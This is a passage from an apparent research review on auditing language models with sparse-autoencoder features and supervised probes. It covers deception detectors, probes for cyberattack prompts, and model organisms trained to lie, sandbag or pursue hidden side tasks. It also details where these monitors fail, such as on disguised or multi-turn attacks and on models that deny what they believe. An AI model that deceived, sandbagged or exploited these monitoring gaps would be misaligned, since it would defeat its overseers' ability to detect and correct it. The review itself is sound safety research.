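Boosting reconstructs activations best on all three models, and its lead is well outside the 95% intervals, which are all narrower than ±0.005. Bagging beats the enlarged dictionary only on Gemma.

The stability results are weaker evidence for pooling. Both kinds of ensemble score at least about twice as high as the enlarged dictionary, but so does an ordinary dictionary. Boosting improves on the ordinary dictionary by only 0.002 or 0.003. Bagging improves on it by about 0.05, but it doesn't change the dictionaries it combines. Its score is higher because each feature can find a match in 32 other dictionaries instead of four. The enlarged dictionary was also at a disadvantage, because Gadgil and colleagues let it use about as many active features per token as the whole boosted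 ensemble. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds falls as dictionary size or the number of active features increases. So the table is a good argument against one very large dictionary, but it doesn't show that pooling makes features more reproducible.

### Detecting and removing concepts

For an auditor, it matters more whether the pooled features are useful. Gadgil and colleagues tested this on Pythia-70M with four classification tasks. For each task, they picked the feature whose average strength differed most between training texts with and without the concept, then fitted a logistic regression using that feature alone. The table gives accuracy on new texts, with 95% intervals.

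| Task | One ordinary dictionary | One enlarged dictionary | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | 0.618 ± 0.030 | 0.600 ± 0.032 | 0.631 ± 0.036 | 0.624 ± 0.037 |
| Programming language of code | 0.711 ± 0.020 | 0.682 ± 0.025 | 0.715 ± 0.012 | 0.682 ± 0.021 |
| Topic of news articles | 0.733 ± 0.021 | 0.746 ± 0.021 | 0.742 ± 0.037 | 0.759 ± 0.021 |
| Language of European Parliament texts | 0.938 ± 0.016 | 0.942 ± 0.009 | 0.943 ± 0.016 | 0.920 ± 0.015 |

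Most of these differences are small compared with their intervals. Bagging's 3.3-point lead over the enlarged dictionary on code is slightly larger than the noise, but an ordinary dictionary does almost as well as bagging there. Boosting's 2.2-point loss on the parliamentary texts is about equally clear. Bagging looks better on larger models. On Gemma 2 2B, it reached 0.883 (±0.029) on sentiment, compared with 0.797 (±0.058) for an ordinary dictionary. This may be because eight runs give eight chances to learn one good broad feature.

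Bagging's duplicates become a problem once the classifier can use several features. With five features on Pythia-70M, bagging scored worst on every task. On code, it scored 0.728, compared with 0.805 for an ordinary dictionary, probably because the five best features in the pool are near-copies of one another.

The second use case was removing a spurious correlation. Gadgil and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professions apart from short biographies in which, for example, all the professors were men and all the nurses women. They then switched off the 20 features most associated with gender and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

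score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy of the biased classifier) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data − accuracy of the biased classifier).

On Pythia-70M, boosting had the best average for all four pairs of professions, but its intervals overlap those of the enlarged dictionary for every pair. At best it closed less than 7% of the gap (a score of 0.066). Bagging did worse than an ordinary dictionary on three of the four pairs and no better on the fourth. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that some gender features remained active because the pool held more than 20 similar ones. On Pythia-160M, the scores were much higher, and boosting clearly beat the enlarged dictionary for professors and nurses (0.778 ± 0.038 against 0.559 ± 0.102) but not for attorneys and teachers (0.341 against 0.358). On Gemma, every method made the classifier for architects and journalists less accurate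 than before.

The pooled dictionaries were compared only with ordinary and enlarged dictionaries. The gender experiment does include a linear classifier on raw activations, but as the classifier to be repaired rather than as a baseline. The results therefore don't show whether eight pooled dictionaries detect a concept better than a single supervised probe, which would take far less compute to train.

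### Pooling, then keeping the most repeatable features

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes a way to pool dictionaries without duplicating features. The method goes through the features of several independently trained dictionaries one at a time and adds a feature to the pool only if its cosine similarity to every feature already there is below 0.7. It then estimates each pooled feature's reappearance probability from the source dictionaries and initializes a new dictionary of ordinary size with the 16,384 most probable features. Finally, it trains that dictionary on about 2 million tokens, a five-hundredth of the number used for each source dictionary.

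On GPT-2, the pooled dictionary explained nearly as much variance as a standard dictionary and had far fewer features that almost never reappear. Even with only four source dictionaries, most of the selected features had a high probability of reappearing. A dictionary built from the features least likely to reappear did much worse, even compared with one that started from random weights and trained for the same short time.

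On standard benchmarks, the new dictionary scored slightly higher than an ordinary one on detecting concepts with a single feature (0.673 against 0.656) and on label quality (0.850 against 0.818). It scored slightly lower on removing spurious correlations (0.258 against 0.269). These scores have no uncertainty intervals, so the safest conclusion is that the procedure makes the dictionary little or no less useful.

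The brief tuning partly undoes the selection. In one run, every chosen feature had a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3 before tuning, but some fell below that afterwards. Directions that don't reappear reliably seem to help with reconstruction, and training moves some features towards them. An auditor would therefore have to remeasure reappearance after tuning.

This is the most practical way to pool dictionaries if the aim is one compact dictionary that others can reproduce. But choosing the most probable features applies the replication standard to the whole pool at once. If only one of ten runs learned "withholding information from the user", that feature would almost certainly be missing from the new dictionary.

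### Training single dictionaries to agree

Several groups have tried to make individual dictionaries more reproducible, which would reduce the need for a pool. Jedryszek and Crook penalized the encoder weights, which switched off about 90% of the dictionary. The surviving features gave somewhat better control over the model. When the researchers added a feature's direction to the activations as the model generated text, an AI judge counted 13.0% of trials as successful, compared with 6.3% for the ordinary dictionary. But only 185 of 300 sampled features received a usable label, while all 300 from the ordinary dictionary did, and the trials excluded unlabelled features.

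Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, found a method that keeps the features alive. In ordinary dictionaries, the product of a feature's encoder and decoder directions tends to be either near 1 or near 0, and features near 0 are less likely to have a match in another dictionary. Aligned training fixes the product at 1 for every feature:

Eᵢ · Dᵢ = 1.

This removes some of the freedom that leads different seeds to different solutions, and it adds no settings to tune. In ReLU dictionaries with 4,096 features, the share of dead features fell from about 20% to nearly zero, and reconstruction improved. Dictionaries with 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B were also more similar across seeds from early in training. The tests covered only Gemma and Pythia-160M, but this looks like the most promising change to a single dictionary, since it makes results more consistent across seeds without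 losing features or accuracy.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest improvement in similarity between runs, but this result has since turned out to be misleading. The method required every feature direction to be a weighted average of real activations, allowing a small deviation. In practice, it used weighted averages of 32,000 cluster centres computed from the data. On DINOv2, an image model, average similarity between runs rose from 0.542 with TopK to 0.927, with almost the same explained variance.

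But all the runs started from the same cluster centres, so their decoder directions were identical before training began. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) separated the effect of this shared start from that of the archetypal constraint on Pythia-160M, measuring the average distance between matched features (1 minus their cosine similarity). Ordinary TopK dictionaries ended 0.200 apart with random starts and 0.112 apart with the shared start, while archetypal dictionaries with the shared start ended 0.170 apart. In a separate test, archetypal dictionaries with random starts grew similar more slowly than ordinary ones. The paper covers only one layer of one language model and images from a single category, and it tried no other settings. It is still convincing that the agreement came from the shared start, because that start produced more agreement without the archetypal constraint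 than with it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also reports that archetypal dictionaries reconstructed text activations poorly.

Similar caution applies to Mutual Feature Regularization (2024), which trains several dictionaries in parallel and pushes them towards the same features, so its runs aren't independent either.

### How many runs should contain a feature

An auditor with a pool has to decide how many dictionaries must contain a feature before it is worth investigating. Suppose a concept has a probability of 0.3 of getting its own feature in any one run, about the share of features that two seeds had in common on Llama 3 8B. If the runs are independent, the probability that at least *v* of eight contain it is

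P(at least v) = Σ from i = v to 8 of C(8, i) · 0.3ⁱ · 0.7⁸⁻ⁱ,

where C(8, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs from eight. All eight runs miss the concept with probability 0.7⁸, or 5.8%, so the pool contains it at least once 94% of the time. Exactly one run contains it 19.8% of the time, which leaves about 75% for two or more. The probability that all eight contain it is 0.3⁸, or about 1 in 15,000.

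The same formula applies to false leads, but with a lower probability. Suppose the audit concerns 100 real concepts, each with a 0.3 probability of appearing in a given run, and training can also produce 5,000 meaningless features, each with a probability of 0.02. These numbers are invented to show the trade-off between the rules.

| Rule | Real concepts found | Real concepts missed | False leads |
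|---|---|---|---|
| Use one dictionary | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| In at least one of eight | 94 | 6 | 746 |
| In at least two of eight | 74 | 26 | 52 |
| In at least four of eight | 19 | 81 | 0 |
| In all eight | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Requiring a feature to appear in two of eight dictionaries finds more than twice as many real concepts as using a single dictionary, with about half as many false leads. Accepting every feature in the pool finds another 20 concepts but adds almost 700 false leads. Requiring a match in every dictionary works poorly for concepts like these, and the rule gets stricter with each dictionary the auditor trains.

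But real features don't all have the same probability of appearing in a run. Paulo and Belrose found 42% overlap between two seeds on Pythia-160M. If every feature had a 42% chance of a match in each new run, only 1.3% (0.58⁸) would have no match in any of the other eight dictionaries. The actual figure was about 35%. Many features are therefore much less likely to reappear than the average suggests, while others reappear almost every time. A concept with a probability of only 0.05 per run will appear at least once in eight runs 34% of the time, but at least twice only 6% of the time. The two-run rule will therefore miss most rare problems, which may be the ones an audit most needs to find.

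Voting also fails to remove merged features such as "blue square", because many runs may learn them.

### What pooling costs

Gadgil and colleagues needed about 11 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, to train an ordinary dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, and 60 hours to train the enlarged one. Eight bagged dictionaries took 89 hours and eight boosted ones took 125. Bagged dictionaries can train at the same time on separate chips, so all eight can finish in about 11 hours, but boosted ones have to train one after another.

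The work of reviewing the features may be harder to reduce. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, each of the nine dictionaries had 32,768 features, of which about 11,500 appeared in no other run, for a total of more than 100,000 one-off features. An auditor who accepts anything in the pool has to label and search all of them. An auditor who follows the two-run rule discards them unread, including interpretable ones such as the feature for Supreme Court citations. Bagging also multiplies the number of active features on each token. If each dictionary allows 64, a pool of eight has 512, many of them near-copies.

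Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a less compute-intensive way to predict which features will reappear. They trained a classifier on six statistics from a single dictionary, such as how often each feature is active. For TopK dictionaries on Pythia-70M, its AUROC was 0.869, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 means every stable feature ranks above every unstable one. Activation frequency alone scored 0.610. The best single predictor was how close a feature is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions reappeared more often, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

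The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models without new labels, so an auditor might not have to train several dictionaries for each model. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 when the researchers rescaled the statistics to that model, but 0.414, worse than guessing, when they didn't. These scores probably overstate how well the method works, because Lim and colleagues left out the features that are hardest to classify, those that matched in some runs but not others. The classifier's predictions could help auditors choose which features to examine first, but they would still need to retrain dictionaries to confirm an important finding.

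## The case for supervised probes, and how they fare on unfamiliar cases

An auditor using a supervised probe doesn't need features to reappear, but the result depends on the labelled examples. Studies from 2026 suggest that this dependence is a serious weakness when the audited cases differ from the training set.

### Building a probe

An auditor who wants to detect "withholding information from the user" first labels conversations with and without it. The two sets should otherwise be as similar as possible, because the probe will be fitted to any difference that separates them. If all the examples of withholding involve refunds, the probe may detect refunds instead.

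Researchers who study deception often create close pairs by changing only the instructions. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model state the same fact twice, once when told to pretend to be an honest person and once when told to pretend to be a deceptive one. They took this method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The two replies have identical wording, and the probe gets no activations from their last five tokens. It might get activations from "The blue whale is the", but not from the word that makes the sentence true or false.

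The auditor then chooses a layer, often near the middle of the model. To get one score for the whole reply, the auditor can use only the last token, average over all tokens or take the highest-scoring token.

After fitting the logistic regression, the auditor sets a threshold, the score above which the probe raises an alarm. The auditor usually chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 1%, and finds the score that produces it on a separate set of harmless examples. Mistakes in this step can change the result a lot. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the figure fell to 73.2%.

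The last step is to test the probe on examples not used to fit it or choose its threshold. Examples from the same source as the training set show whether the probe learned anything. Out-of-distribution examples are a better guide to how it will perform in an audit, because an auditor rarely knows what the real cases will look like.

### What takes the place of the seed

The fitting step chooses *w* and *b* to minimise

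Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where *yᵢ* is 1 if example *i* has the property and −1 if it doesn't. The first part penalises wrong or hesitant predictions. The second, called an L2 penalty, discourages a long *w*. To see why there is only one minimum, start anywhere and move in a straight line, changing *w* in proportion to some vector *v* and *b* in proportion to some number *c*. The curvature along that line is

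Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(v·xᵢ + c)² + λ‖v‖²,

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the probe currently assigns to example *i*. This is positive unless *v* and *c* are both zero, so the objective curves upwards along every line. With two separate minima, it would have to curve downwards somewhere between them.

The penalty is needed because activations often have more entries than the auditor has examples. Some direction will then usually separate the two groups perfectly, and without a penalty the loss would keep falling as *w* grew longer, so the final *w* would depend on when training stopped.

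A single minimum makes the fit repeatable only for a given set of examples, layer and way of combining tokens. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to see which of these choices matters most. The pair of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

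The share for layers may be small only because of the few layers they tried, which on Gemma were 20, 25 and 31. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, trained a similar probe at two layers of Llama 3.3 70B. On one dataset of lies, its AUROC was 0.109 at layer 20, far worse than guessing, and 0.936 at layer 40.

The choice of tokens can matter more on unfamiliar data too. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), a deception probe that averaged over tokens scored 1.000 on familiar examples and 0.722 on unfamiliar ones. A probe that used only the last token scored 0.996 and 0.571. A test on familiar examples would have given an auditor almost no reason to prefer one over the other. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that results were worse in every case when a direction fitted on last tokens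 was used to score every token and the highest score was kept. An auditor should therefore fit the probe on the same kind of token that it will later score.

With few examples, a probe's direction can also be unreliable even when its accuracy is good. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes a check for this. The researchers had 64 examples per concept and activations with 2,048 entries. They resampled the examples 200 times, refitted the probe each time and counted the direction as stable if its average cosine similarity to the original was above 0.8. This is similar to measuring whether a dictionary feature reappears, but refitting a logistic regression takes very little compute. Auditors should run this check before saying that a particular direction represents withholding, though they can skip it if they only want the probe to raise alarms.

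### Rare problems and false alarms

Even an excellent probe can produce mostly false alarms if the problem is rare. Suppose a probe catches 99% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that the model withholds information in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. Among a million conversations, 100 are real cases, and the probe catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are true is

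(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

The same probe is much more useful if the auditor can make the problem more common. In test scenarios where the model withholds information one time in ten, about 92% of alarms would be true. It also helps to have a slower method review every alarm. If that method confirmed 95% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms in the first example, about 94 real cases and 100 false ones would remain, assuming it doesn't make the same mistakes as the probe.

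AUROC can hide this problem because it summarises performance over all thresholds, including ones that produce too many false alarms to be usable. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use tools, a probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

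Thresholds also go out of date. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that ordinary model updates can shift the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold while AUROC barely changes, so checking AUROC misses most of the damaging updates. Measuring the false-alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts catches most of them. Resetting the threshold on such prompts brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. An auditor who reuses a probe on a new version of a model should at least reset the threshold this way.

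### Probes in production

The best practical evidence for probes comes from Google. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts that Gemini 2.5 Flash receives. This is difficult because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. Security experts labelled short attack prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, such as a request to explain how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach.

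Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on activations from a middle layer, mostly using short prompts. They chose the thresholds on a validation set and tested on data that differed from both the training and validation sets, including prompts padded with public code, often to more than 900,000 tokens. They compared methods by a weighted average of their error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The comparison included simpler probes and Gemini models that classified each prompt from its text.

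| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Missed disguised attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
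| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as classifier | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The linear probe misses almost every long attack because it averages. A 900-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only a thousandth of the score. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it still missed 88%. Taking the single highest-scoring token goes too far the other way, because a long harmless prompt has many chances to contain one suspicious token. One probe of this kind caught every long attack and raised false alarms on 44% of the harmless long prompts. The selected probe is a compromise.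 In simplified form, its score is

max over t of (Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ) / (Σⱼ αⱼ),

where *vⱼ* is the score of token *j*, *αⱼ* is its learned weight and the sums cover the ten tokens ending at *t*. A few suspicious tokens close together can then trigger an alarm, however long the prompt is.

The selected probe did nearly as well as the Gemini classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, because it reuses activations that Gemini already computes. Sending the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave lower error than either method alone, although the error bars are wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work. Anthropic also uses a probe as the first stage of a production system. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that their system costs a fortieth as much to run as their earlier single classifier and flags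 0.05% of real traffic.

Most of the Gemini probes are small neural networks, so the random seed affects them too, but not much. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe with 100 seeds and kept the version that did best on the validation set. This typically lowered the test error by 0.003 compared with a middling seed, whereas replacing the averaging linear probe with the best type of probe lowered it by 0.039.

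Distribution shift is the bigger problem. Kramár and colleagues knew that users would send long prompts, so they could design the probe to handle them or train on them at 22 times the cost. But the selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story. They write that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. An auditor faces a similar difficulty with any kind of misbehaviour that nobody thought to include in the training set.

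### Lies unlike the training examples

Deception is a harder test for probes than cyberattacks, because nobody has a collection of confirmed lies by a highly capable model with its own hidden aims. Researchers instead train probes on lies they asked models to tell, and hope the probes will also detect lies that a model with hidden aims tells unprompted.

Natarajan and colleagues tested this on ten datasets, including lies told under pressure and deliberate underperformance. Their generic probe, trained on the honest and deceptive instructions described above, had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative they could select in advance reached 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset in hindsight, from a set of probes that each targeted one kind of deception, raised the average to 0.797. Yet probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on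 nine of the ten. The activations contain something that separates honest from deceptive replies within each dataset, but a probe trained on other data often fails to detect it.

Natarajan and colleagues therefore advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. Choosing the best probe after seeing the results overstates how well this approach works, but they have some evidence that choosing in advance would also help. On artificial datasets for 16 kinds of deception, the matching probe beat the generic one in 12. The advice is sensible for a developer with a specific worry, but less useful to an auditor who doesn't know which kind of lie to expect, and even less so to one looking for a problem that has no labels.

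They also argue that instruction-pair probes detect the intention to deceive, because the choice of instructions matters much more than the choice of facts. Their own example raises doubts about this. A model told to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully. The generic probe still flagged the answer as deceptive, so it may have been responding to disobedience.

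von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested that possibility directly. They collected 8,916 replies from three models, some speaking as an ordinary assistant and others as one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then scored the replies with eight probes from earlier work. Most did well at first. But every true reply came with the assistant's instructions and every false one with a character's, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instructions.

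To remove that clue, they placed both kinds of reply under the character's instructions. In a further test, the correct answer broke an instruction and the wrong one followed it. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model would answer either "(13)" or "[11]". The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for the new probe and five of the eight earlier ones. A value below 0.5 means the probe rated the false answers as more truthful.

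| What the probe was trained on | Different instructions | Same instructions | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| 129,776 honest and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
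| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below chance on the last test. The eighth scored 0.956, but it did badly on other tests, and its scores seem to be inverted in general. So these probes had largely learned to detect whether the model was following instructions, which usually goes together with honesty in their training data.

The proposed remedy is to break that link by adding training questions where the instructions demand the wrong answer, with both answers present and labelled by whether they are true. These data target exactly the confusion in the last test, so the new probe's perfect score there is expected. Its score of 0.976 with the same instructions is better evidence. There are probably more confusions to find, though. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three special tests that von Klinski and colleagues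 designed, yet scored only 0.171 when both kinds of reply came with the same instructions.

Al Zami and colleagues studied lies that are even harder to separate from honest replies. In one dataset, a model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it does. An honest reply may use the same sentence. The layer-40 probe mentioned earlier scored 0.936 on this dataset, but checking whether a reply denies knowledge scored 0.916 without using any activations. On replies with identical wording, the probe's score fell to 0.779. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary replies, the probe caught none of the 139 lies.

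They tried two directions that need no labelled lies. For the first, they had the model play 12 deceptive and 13 honest roles and took the difference between the average activations:

d = (average over deceptive roles) − (average over honest roles).

Across six datasets on Llama 3.3 70B, the role-play direction had an average AUROC of 0.916, while probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the other five. However, the direction mainly follows wording. On the identical denials it scored 0.721, which is within the range of random directions (up to 0.733). It also did worse than ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-72B, one of the four models.

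The second direction comes from comparing 60 questions that the model can answer with 60 that nobody can, with the same denial written in after each. It reached 0.793 on the identical denials, above the random range. It also exceeded that range on Mistral and, barely, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where only 34 lies were available. Al Zami and colleagues applied the sum of the two directions to the datasets of a public lie-detection competition, where it would have ranked 16th of 30 entries. An ordinary supervised probe would have ranked 5th. At thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest replies, none of the detectors they compared caught half the lies on any model. Methods without labels are a useful addition, but they don't solve the transfer problem.

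More varied training data may help more with unfamiliar cases. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of setting and labelled whether each contains a statement that contradicts something earlier in the conversation. They trained probes on this data and tested them on agents with a legitimate task and a secret one. After each action, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best language model that read the agent's actions without its private reasoning. The probes were still improving with more data when the full training set was used.

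This is the strongest evidence that probes can handle unfamiliar cases, because they were trained mostly on simple, artificial data and tested on long runs by capable agents. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues set the 1% false-alarm thresholds on the test data, so the reported catch rates are somewhat optimistic. In a second environment with longer runs, they had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task" to keep false alarms down, and an auditor may not know enough to be that specific. They name false positives as a remaining obstacle to real use.

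### When the labels are at fault

A good probe can score poorly if the labels don't mark what the researchers wanted to detect. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this problem is common in research on deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be reacting to the name, without any plan to mislead. A model playing a dishonest character may be writing fiction. Some prompts also seem to change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. A dataset that labels the claim as a lie could mark a probe wrong for correctly finding no deception.

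Hollinsworth and colleagues detect false statements, which avoids judging intentions but still requires knowing what the model believes. Von Klinski and colleagues settle this by defining a lie as anything that contradicts what the ordinary assistant says when it has no reason to lie. A probe that tracks the flat-earther character's beliefs therefore fails their test, although it might accurately detect something else.

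Sometimes the training labels fit two targets equally well. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, set up a game in which a model should tell an ally the value of a secret bit (0 or 1) and tell a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. With a rival they are always opposite, which means that

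AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

On a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to play the game, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the model clearly still had the information in a form a probe could read. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole gain.

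Jayabahu also found that supervised probes can be unstable in a way similar to dictionary features. He gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different sets of instructions for the game and refitted the probe for each. In conversations with rivals, the refitted probes' AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe, fitted once and used for all 14, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On the conversations where the refitted probe scored 0.080, the fixed probe scored 0.986, although both had been perfect on held-out conversations with allies. Even though each fit has a single best solution, auditors who fit probes to slightly different examples could still reach opposite conclusions.

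Models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they supposedly deny. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that they do; the models may only have learned to produce certain words. The team therefore trained 13 models that state the hidden belief in their private reasoning and deny it in their answers. The typical accuracy of the three detectors that don't read the reasoning fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on these models, where 0.50 is chance. Bad labels are less likely to explain this drop, so the detectors seem to have failed to transfer. Cooney and colleagues leave open how well detectors would work on models trained to evade them.

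Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their own probes on seven of these models and an eighth they had trained themselves. They got an AUROC between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight. This suggests that richer training data can help probes catch much of what earlier ones missed, although the two studies use different measures and Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the clearer cases. The probes also had little advantage over the much simpler method of measuring how strongly the model leaned towards admitting a lie when asked. That method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for their most complex probe.

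Their worst result, 63%, came from a model trained to do badly at mathematics and deny it. The score rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the model doing badly, so the model may have lacked information about its habit until then. The eighth model steers business customers towards a particular cloud provider but behaves normally with customers on a free plan. When business customers asked about this goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials. When free customers asked the same question, it flagged only 2%, so an auditor who tested only as a free customer would have missed the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it is dealing with free customers.

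One way to tell these situations apart is to train a second probe on some of the unfamiliar cases. If it succeeds where the first one failed, as Natarajan and colleagues found on nine datasets, the activations contain a usable signal, but that signal may not track the intended concept. For "withholding information from the user", the auditor would also want conversations in which the company instructs the model to disclose something and it doesn't, and others in which the company forbids disclosure and the model discloses anyway. A probe that detects disobedience will flag both kinds, while a probe that detects withholding will flag only the first.

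## The case for using unstable features as leads, and its record in auditing tests

To build each probe described above, someone chose a problem, such as lying or cyberattacks, and labelled examples of it. An auditor can't do that for a problem nobody has thought of, and even a broad probe for deception may miss unfamiliar kinds of lie. A dictionary needs no labels, so one of its features may correspond to a problem that nobody anticipated.

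A feature can help in this way without being reproducible. Suppose the customer-service model's auditor treats the "withholding information from the user" feature only as a reason to look more closely at the refund conversations. The company's instructions mention a 30-day right to a refund, and the auditor finds that the model left it out of 12 of the 20 replies where it applied. The evidence is now the instructions and the replies, which colleagues can check even if they retrain the dictionary and don't find the feature again.

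An auditor can also check a lead against the training data, or change the prompt or the activations and measure the effect. A lead that fails these checks wastes some time but doesn't become a false finding.

This is a good argument for using something other than a probe, but not necessarily a dictionary. Auditors can also look for leads by chatting with the model, searching its training data or asking another language model to guess what is wrong. The case for dictionaries depends on whether features supply leads that auditors would miss using methods that take fewer resources.

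### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue for using dictionaries this way in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Their distinction matches the earlier one between detection and discovery. The concept is an input in detection and in steering, as when a researcher tries to make the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, but it is the output in discovery. A discovered concept can still be familiar, since a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing whether it makes people click on a headline.

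The five researchers take their main example, what makes headlines engaging, from their own earlier study. They trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of the headlines, selected the features that predicted engagement, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis of the form "headlines that contain this concept get more engagement". The method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models or prompting a language model did, and raters found them more helpful.

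Supporters of using unstable features as leads also cite Anthropic's work on how a model writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model chooses its rhyme in advance, and the researchers confirmed it by intervening on the model.

In the headline study, researchers need the feature only until they have named the concept. They can then label the headlines directly and test whether the concept predicts clicks, without using activations. Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that an unreliable feature therefore does less harm in discovery than in detection. A feature that is inactive on half the headlines about protests makes a poor protest detector, but it can still give someone the idea of testing whether mentioning protests predicts clicks.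 They don't discuss features that vary between seeds, but the same reasoning applies, because an auditor only has to find a useful feature once.

Later checks catch false leads, but they don't reveal better leads that another dictionary would have contained. They also have to use fresh data. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 meaningless features for a link with customer complaints and keeps those that pass at the usual 5% significance level. About 50 will pass by luck, and they will look just as good if the auditor rechecks them on the same conversations. On new conversations, only two or three of the 50 would pass again.

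Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that some researchers consider tasks with known concepts more important. Auditors need to handle both known and unknown concepts, but results on headlines and couplets are weak evidence about auditing a model that hides something.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

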